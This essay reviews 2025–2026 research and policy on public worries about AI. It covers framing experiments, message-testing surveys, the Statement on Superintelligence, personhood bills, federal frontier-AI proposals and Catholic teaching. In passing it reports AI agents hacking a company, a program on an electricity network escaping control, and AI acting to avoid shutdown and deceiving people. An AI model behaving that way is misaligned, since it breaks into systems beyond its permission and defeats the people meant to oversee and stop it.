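The verdicts in the last column account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance.

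The headlines had the effect their subject would suggest. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction claim were right about individual readers. The results fit better with general concern, in which one alarming story makes AI look a little worse in every respect.

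The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Participants in that experiment rated a single statement about present harms, and a deepfake may have seemed minor after five headlines about catastrophe. The third experiment, in which people rated every statement, didn't repeat the drop. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect on impact in the third experiment between -0.2 and +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely under those conditions.

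In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since a catastrophe should matter more than a biased hiring decision. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* slightly overstates these results, because none of the three questions asked how alarmed people were, and someone can be certain that AI spreads misinformation without caring much about it.

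The experiments don't cover all four worries either. The catastrophe items are closest to the loss-of-control worry, and the present harms include bias, misinformation and job loss. The results therefore suggest that a message about losing control leaves worries about jobs and misuse roughly unchanged. The experiments didn't test the songwriter's worry, because no item concerned human distinctiveness.

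### Attention that somebody has to divide up

A person can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Suppose a committee has ten days for AI and plans to spend six on hiring software and four on scams. After a month of headlines about runaway machines, it gives five of the ten days to that subject instead. Hiring software then loses at least one day, even if voters are as concerned about it as before. The critics often have this kind of distraction in mind, and a survey of individuals can't detect it.

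*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented social and economic harms. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is not "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

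In the committee example, the headlines could instead persuade parliament to give AI 20 days rather than ten, and hiring software might then keep its six days and gain a few more. The total for AI isn't fixed, because AI competes with housing and defence for time. Testing this would mean counting hearings, bills, grants and news stories before and after a burst of warnings, and comparing them with the counts for a subject that had no such burst. Ratings by members of the public can't replace those counts.

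Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks against each other, and measured support for AI policies and for a petition. Their article focuses on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the catastrophe headlines increased support for any particular law.

### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what campaigners should say first to make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They ran the study as an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

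Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw a given message about three times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

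The scores only show how the messages compare with one another. In a simple version, a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as most compelling and loses one whenever someone picks it as least compelling, so the scores of all the messages add up to zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would move people to act, and some must score above zero even if none would. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test only shows that it is less compelling than jobs or children. The test had no group that read no messages, and it didn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

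Averaging can also obscure the views of the people a campaign most needs. Suppose 15% of the public always find a message about extinction the most compelling, and everyone else always finds it the least compelling. The message would rank last by a wide margin, but it might still bring in more volunteers than one that nearly everybody considers second-best.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but it was second-worst in some groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, two messages scored about zero, and the third, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the average considerably. The wording of the existential risk messages could have mattered as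 much. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that the most persuasive of five policy messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. It is easier to write a message like that about layoffs than about extinction.

The test comes from a campaigning organisation, and one co-writer works at Blue State, an agency. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so these affiliations don't mean they wanted messages about it to do badly. They argue that anger about jobs and children could lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also protect against catastrophe. They admit that this could fail, for instance if lawmakers only set age limits for chatbots.

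The ranking is better supported than their explanation for it. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that this happens with AI. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study made participants think catastrophe more possible, so those participants did not simply shut it out. People may believe a warning about extinction and still find it a poor reason to write to a representative.

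The test had two gaps that matter for the four worries. It had no theme on human uniqueness, although Seismic's focus groups had talked about respect and replaceability, so nobody knows how a message about the worth of human songwriting would have ranked. It also took place before the events of 2026. A message about AI agents escaping control was abstract in October 2025, but a year later campaigners could name a company that AI agents had hacked. By Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning, that should make the theme stronger.

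*extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Hoes and Gilardi's result to argue, similarly, for starting with concerns the public already has. The result suggests that a speaker can mention extinction without making listeners care less about jobs. It doesn't show which subject should come first, because no group in those experiments read about both.

### A speech about jobs

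If jobs make the most compelling message, a speech about jobs should move people to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Randomly assigned groups read one of three statements about automation and AI from an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one combined the two.

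| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | -3.5 points |
| Optimistic | -2.6 points | -2.9 points | -3.0 points |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention to about 71% but didn't make people any more willing to sign, so the ranking of messages may not predict action. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one.

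The statements did little to steer people towards policies that matched their message. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, perhaps because any mention of the subject makes people want something done. The clearest match was a tax on robots, which was more popular among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one.

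Battiston and colleagues could in principle have shown whether a speech about jobs raises other worries. Each participant gave two arguments for or against intervention, and software sorted these into categories that included "security risks" and "bad for humanity". The main analysis merges these categories into broader groups. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because a participant who used one argument on jobs had only one left for any other worry.

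About two months later, the researchers went back to 2,991 of the participants and found no remaining effect on policy views. The US had held a presidential election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, but the effect of a single statement probably fades quickly in quieter times too. Only about 3% of the original sample signed a petition on the website.

### Catastrophe in a text and in a lecture hall

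Longer warnings about catastrophe can change opinions within an hour, but the evidence on which opinions shift is patchy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on severe risks from AI. One excerpt compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons.

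The researchers tested for change with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. A factor of 37 in favour of change means the observed answers are 37 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The evidence was overwhelming that people became more negative about AI's impact on society, and strong (a factor of 37) that they lost confidence in safety testing. The evidence favoured little or no change in beliefs about machines replacing human work, by a factor of seven.

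Oddly, it is unclear whether reading a packet about catastrophic risk made people agree more strongly with statements about losing control of AI, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. With 97 readers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The questions on control and on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of any change or lack of one. The question on AI's overall impact on society was the same both times.

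If the fall in confidence is real, it is a problem for campaigners who want compulsory safety tests, because a frightening text may convince people both that the danger is serious and that testing won't help. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about support for any law, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

In the rest of their experiment, another 718 people read either a humanlike or a plain description of language models or recommendation systems. The wording made little difference to their views, including on loss of control. Describing how a model "thinks" seems to affect people's views much less than describing what it might do.

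*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about advanced AI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

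Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from 50% to 70%, which is only one step, because respondents chose from seven ranges. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
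| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The pattern makes sense if newcomers heard arguments that the others already knew, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that people dismiss extinction when they first hear about it. The fall among experts comes from two people.

The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of everything else about the evening. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Forty people completed only the first survey, and they may have been the ones who disagreed most. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American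 voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge most of these limits.

Because the event is on video, researchers could later run a study that randomly shows people either the recording or a lecture on something else. They could also ask about jobs, misuse and human distinctiveness, which the Harvard survey left out. Questions about particular laws would help too, because people can agree that something should be a "global priority" without supporting a licence or a pause.

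### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a message about human dignity or uniqueness with one about loss of control and then measured support for named policies. None seems to have combined the two messages either. Among the closest studies, the Corion experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* measured support for bans, but their texts described a machine without arguing for a particular concern. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers experiments with 7,867 US adults, but all the messages were about bias. One definition of AI tested in its pilot survey added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness "like humans do", which would reassure people about human distinctiveness more than worry them.

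Earlier experiments have tested combined messages about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues compared a message about social progress, a message about opening Pandora's box, both messages and neither. People who read about progress supported AI more than those who read about Pandora's box. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement also combined a hopeful message with a fearful one. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, while the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement's effect was closer to the pessimistic one's, although its distance from the midpoint could be due to chance. Two fearful messages might combine quite differently from a fearful and a hopeful one.

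A suitable design would give everyone two short passages of equal length. One group would read two neutral passages, for example about the history of computing. A second would read a warning about human distinctiveness and a neutral passage, a third would read a warning about loss of control and a neutral passage, and a fourth would read both warnings. Without the neutral passages, the combined message would be either longer than the others or half as detailed on each worry.

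Researchers would first test the passages to check that each raises its intended worry more than the other three. A passage about human distinctiveness should not mention lost income, and one about loss of control could use the program on the electricity network. After the main experiment, researchers would ask participants about all four worries and about specific laws, such as compulsory labels on AI-made songs and powers to shut down a dangerous system.

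| Passages | Support for shutdown powers | Support for labels on songs |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Distinctiveness and neutral | 51% | 58% |
| Loss of control and neutral | 58% | 51% |
| Distinctiveness and loss of control | 59% | 54% |

Each passage mainly raises support for the policy that addresses its own worry. If the effects added up, the last row would show 59% in both columns, because each policy would gain eight points from the passage about its own worry and one point from the other. Shutdown powers reach 59%, but labels reach only 54%. In this invented case, a campaign that joined the worries would get five points less support for labels than if the effects had added up, perhaps because a song seems trivial next to a machine that nobody can stop. Real results could just as easily show a gain, if each passage persuaded people whom the other did not.

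Detecting such a five-point shortfall with 80% probability would take about 12,500 people, because it depends on the differences between all four groups. Detecting an average shift of five points in support from one passage would take about 3,100. Battiston and colleagues recruited only slightly fewer than 12,500. Half the participants should answer the policy questions before the questions about worries, since reading a list of dangers could itself increase support for regulation. Offering participants a real petition for each law would show whether they act on their views, and a second survey two months later would show whether any effects last.

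## Declarations and laws that join or separate the worries

Campaigners, legislators and the Catholic Church have already combined worries about human distinctiveness and loss of control in public documents, without experiments to guide them. A document can combine the worries in its reasons or in its demands. One petition might cite lost jobs, lost dignity and machines escaping human control but ask only for safety tests. Another might ask for safety tests, labels on generated songs and retraining for translators. A translator who signs the first petition because she fears for her job gains nothing unless the safety tests happen to protect it.

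Declarations and laws like these show what people demanded and what legislators enacted, but not why the public supported them. A signature doesn't record the signer's reasons, and legislators can pass a law for reasons that few voters share. We also can't know who would have signed the same text with one worry left out, because there is no control group.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. FLI's account of the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble lists "human economic obsolescence", the loss of freedom, dignity and control, risks to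 national security and possible extinction. These reasons include three of the four worries, and the item on national security is close to the fourth, misuse.

The demand is much narrower. Signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The consensus condition addresses loss of control, but a superintelligence that scientists agreed was controllable could still put the translator out of work and write better songs than the songwriter. Only the buy-in condition could cover their worries, since the public could refuse for any reason.

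News coverage did not always mention both conditions for lifting the ban. The first sentence of *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) described a ban that would last until the technology was reliably safe and controllable, but left out the public's consent.

The signers were unusually varied. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Transformer discloses that FLI gives money to its publisher. By the time the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 32,214 people had signed.

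The comments Hardin collected suggest that signers had different worries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned the chance of human extinction. The former Irish president Mary Robinson feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make money from advertising, and said that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. But a chatbot can do all of that without outperforming anyone at most cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would not address his main complaints.

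Signers also disagreed about what they were asking for. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Short texts make such compromises easy because they don't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public buy-in.

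### The poll published with the Statement

Alongside the Statement, FLI released Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" could, among other things, design better AI and outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that its proponents expected enormous benefits and its critics extreme risks. They then rated six risks as reasons not to develop it. The table shows the share who called each a good reason, among all respondents and among those who scored high or low on a quiz about what AI can already do.

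| Possible reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrates in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| AI improves beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
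| Human society and values are transformed | 61% | 66% | 50% |

In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the first five reasons not to build superhuman AI are within two points of each other, less than the 2.2-point margin of error, although a heading calls "replacement" and "extinction" the top reasons. Respondents could call every reason good, so the poll shows that most people accept nearly any argument against superhuman AI, but not which one matters to them. Job loss isn't on this list, but in a similar question about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to build it, and the other five risks got between 59% and 64%.

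The item on society and values is closest to the distinctiveness worry, and knowledge made the least difference on it (16 points between high and low scorers, against 31 for extinction). Part of that pattern comes from the quiz, which counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believed that machines resist control therefore scored higher, and they would naturally find extinction and loss of control better reasons than most people would.

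Tegmark said the poll showed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who didn't choose development "as quickly as possible", including about 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes and others who were undecided. Answers matching the Statement's demand came to 64%, made up of 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI and 34% who wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable.

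### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

While the Statement gives many reasons for a demand about control, some US states have passed or considered laws about human status. Utah's H.B. 249, passed in 2024, bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers land, bodies of water, plants and nonhuman animals, so the law protects the legal status of humans against more than AI. It has no provisions on testing AI systems or shutting them down.

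Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 by the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett, would declare nonsentient any system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*). Under the bill, AI systems could not marry, own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Claggett presented the bill as a way to keep humans firmly in control of machines, Fox News reported.

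The ban on personhood would do little for control in that sense. The program on the electricity network escaped without owning anything, and a court ruling that it was not a person would not have stopped it.

The ban on AI owning property or running a company could matter if an AI escaped human control more slowly. Suppose a program earned money by trading, set up a company and paid people to keep its servers running. Under the ban, a court could freeze the money and dissolve the company. This would block one way a machine might gain power, although the program could still pay a person to sign the papers for it.

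H.B. 469 would also require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety when designing AI systems, and would make users liable in certain cases. Its ban on AI bearing liability would stop a company from answering a lawsuit by blaming its chatbot. These provisions address misuse and, to some degree, loss of control, but a general duty to prioritise safety is much weaker than a test that a system has to pass.

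People whose main concern is loss of control also supported the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, as a witness in favour at a hearing on 4 November 2025.

### Federal proposals on testing and control

Legislators in Congress first combined the worries in one proposal and then separated them. In June 2026 representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It ran to 269 pages, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The draft covered catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, it also covered content moderation and would have made companies disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. In exchange for federal rules,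 states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models.

Ten days after the draft appeared, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. The loss of state powers was a main point of dispute, and it set the worry about losing control of AI against other worries. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Steinhauser praised the draft's focus on loss of control but opposed its limits on states, saying that states had done far more about child safety and consumer protection.

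Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under this bill, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a dangerous model, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The company could challenge the order at a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it. The bill would still have barred states from imposing new duties on developers, but only duties concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

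The summer's incidents changed the debate. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 4 December, Congress had three proposals on advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

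| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

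The shared structure addresses loss of control and some kinds of misuse, but a model that passed every test could still legally replace translators and songwriters.

The sponsors' reasons are broader than their measures. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published two months before the MONITOR Act, discusses developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and also disruption to the economy and everyday life. The remedy it singles out is independent monitors inside AI companies. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published the outline of their bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer had signed the Statement on Superintelligence a year earlier, and Maloy was the outline's only Republican backer.

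### Catholic teaching on dignity, weapons and control

The Catholic Church joins the two worries by answering both from one idea about human beings. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and it bases a person's worth on being created in the image of God, regardless of ability.

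This is an unusual answer to the worry about human distinctiveness. If the songwriter's worth never depended on her talent, a machine that writes better songs does not reduce it. She may still miss the applause, and a songwriter without religious faith may find no comfort in the argument. On this view, the danger to dignity comes from people who use AI to treat others as less than human, for example by reducing workers to data or passing off a machine as a person.

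The note also covers jobs, surveillance, deception and war. On autonomous weapons, it repeats Pope Francis's principle that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". It takes seriously some researchers' concern that such technology could threaten the survival of humanity.

Francis's principle about weapons differs from the worry about losing control. A drone could select its own targets, always choose the ones its commander would have chosen, and switch off on command. Engineers could call it controllable, but it would still violate the principle, which reserves that decision for a person.

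Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. OSV News' *Pope Leo's AI Encyclical Warns of Temptation to Build Future Excluding God* (2026) reports that it appeared on 25 May 2026 and covers unemployment, truth, social control and the ethics of warfare. Social control here means people controlling other people. The encyclical describes human dignity as "threatened by new forms of dehumanization". The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) presents the conviction that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" as Christianity's most original contribution. The encyclical therefore continues the idea of dignity in *Antiqua et Nova*, issued under the previous pope, though its best-known demand is to "disarm" AI.

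The Church's concern about machines that imitate people has also spread to secular campaigns. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, connects an earlier Vatican message about AI simulating empathy and friendship with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's call for a global ban on AI personhood. The two positions are compatible, but neither requires the other. Someone could think a chatbot should never pose as a friend and still want it to have a limited legal status so that people could sue it.

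### The case for joining the worries

Campaigners who join the worries often hope to bring together people who would sign the same text only for different reasons. The Statement on Superintelligence seems to support this hope, since clergy, Nobel laureates and Steve Bannon all signed it. A rough comparison is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It named only one danger from AI, extinction, and its best-known signers were AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The later Statement on Superintelligence, which listed more reasons, drew many more religious and political figures.

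The two texts also differed in their demands. The first was a call to treat the risk of extinction as a global priority, which the head of an AI company can accept without changing any plans. The second was a call for a prohibition. AI had also become much more prominent in the two years between them. The longer list of reasons may have brought in the clergy, but because of these other differences, the comparison can't show that it did.

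A broad coalition can form around a single worry. In September 2026 a group of organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and no override of stronger state laws. The signers, listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), included Consumer Reports, the children's advocates Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Public Citizen. They mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots only as another matter that deserved attention. Several of these groups work mainly on other issues but signed a letter about control, perhaps because that summer's incidents were recent.

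The other argument for joining the worries is that they may have the same cause. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls that cause a "race to replace". It describes AI companies replacing people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and later in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. The songwriter, the translator and the engineer would then be worried about successive stages of one process.

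Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens and people lose influence. These losses reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. People could eventually lose their influence permanently without any machine disobeying an order.

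Much depends on whether people can keep political power once they are no longer economically useful. A state that taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income would still have voters who could remove the government. Norway remains a democracy even though it gets a large share of its revenue from oil. But it was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens still do nearly all the work of running the country, so it is an imperfect guide to a state that could manage without them.

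If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the three federal proposals don't address most of the problem, since a model can pass a safety evaluation and still replace people. Replacement, the shared cause, doesn't explain every case either. The program on the electricity network escaped without replacing anyone, so a law that only slowed replacement would not have prevented the escape.

The Pro-Human Declaration mostly treats the worries separately. Its signers demand an off-switch for powerful systems (loss of control), labels on content that people could mistake for human work (distinctiveness and misuse), no legal personhood for AI (distinctiveness), and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It includes few demands about work, although its preamble mentions replacement in "most jobs". The research institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade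 unions, supported the "spirit" of the Declaration but published a supplement in which it called work "an essential element of human dignity" and added eight policies, among them stronger bargaining rights, training and copyright protection.

The unions joined the coalition, then asked for things the shared text lacked. Their joining was still a success for the coalition, which Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) describes as including faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations. The website at one point listed more than 900 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

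With the Declaration, FLI also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, who chose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). In one pair, 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. That pair combined the questions of who is in charge and how quickly AI develops. Neither statement fit someone who wanted AI to advance quickly under firm human control, so the 80% can't show how many people support the whole programme.

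### The case against joining them

Critics of mixing the two worries can point to laws that address the wrong one. H.B. 469 is the clearest example among these cases. Its sponsor promised control, but its main provisions concern the status of AI, including a ban on AI marriage. If passed, it would impose a general duty about safety in design but do little else for a voter who fears runaway machines.

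A law that addresses one worry can leave out a more common one. The FRONTIER Act has a single subject and doesn't cover job loss, the most common worry on the Public Record's list. The earlier mixed draft had at least included a rule on disclosing layoffs. A legislature that separates the worries has to return to the others later, when attention may have moved on.

A related fear is that people who are reassured about one worry will feel reassured about all of them. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the Corion experiments give a reason to take it seriously. Readers who learned that an AI could feel assumed that it would also act on its own. If people make the same inference in reverse, a law declaring AI nonsentient could convince them that it also cannot disobey, although the program on the electricity network felt nothing and still escaped. Researchers could test this by telling a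 random half of respondents that their state had passed such a law and then asking everyone about losing control of AI.

The Church's documents show that someone can reassure people about one worry without dismissing the others. *Antiqua et Nova* says that no machine can take away people's worth, but also treats weapons and mass unemployment as serious dangers. It does so at length, and the distinction would be harder to make in a campaign slogan or the title of a bill.

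The most practical objection is that a coalition splits when its members have to choose a measure. The history of the Great American AI Act partly supports this. In June, labour and civil society groups opposed a draft that covered both layoffs and catastrophic risk. By September, a wide range of organisations agreed on standards for advanced AI alone. But by then sponsors had also narrowed the limits on state laws, and AI agents had hacked a real company. Any of these changes could have won people over, and Steinhauser's objection in June was about state powers, not the mixture of subjects.

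The Statement on Superintelligence has not yet faced this test, because no government has had to decide whether its conditions are met. If a company presented a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe and controllable, Russell, who wanted adequate safety measures, might be satisfied. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, probably would not be, and neither would a member who had signed because of her job. Those two could argue only over the remaining condition, public buy-in, and each would want the public to refuse for a different reason.
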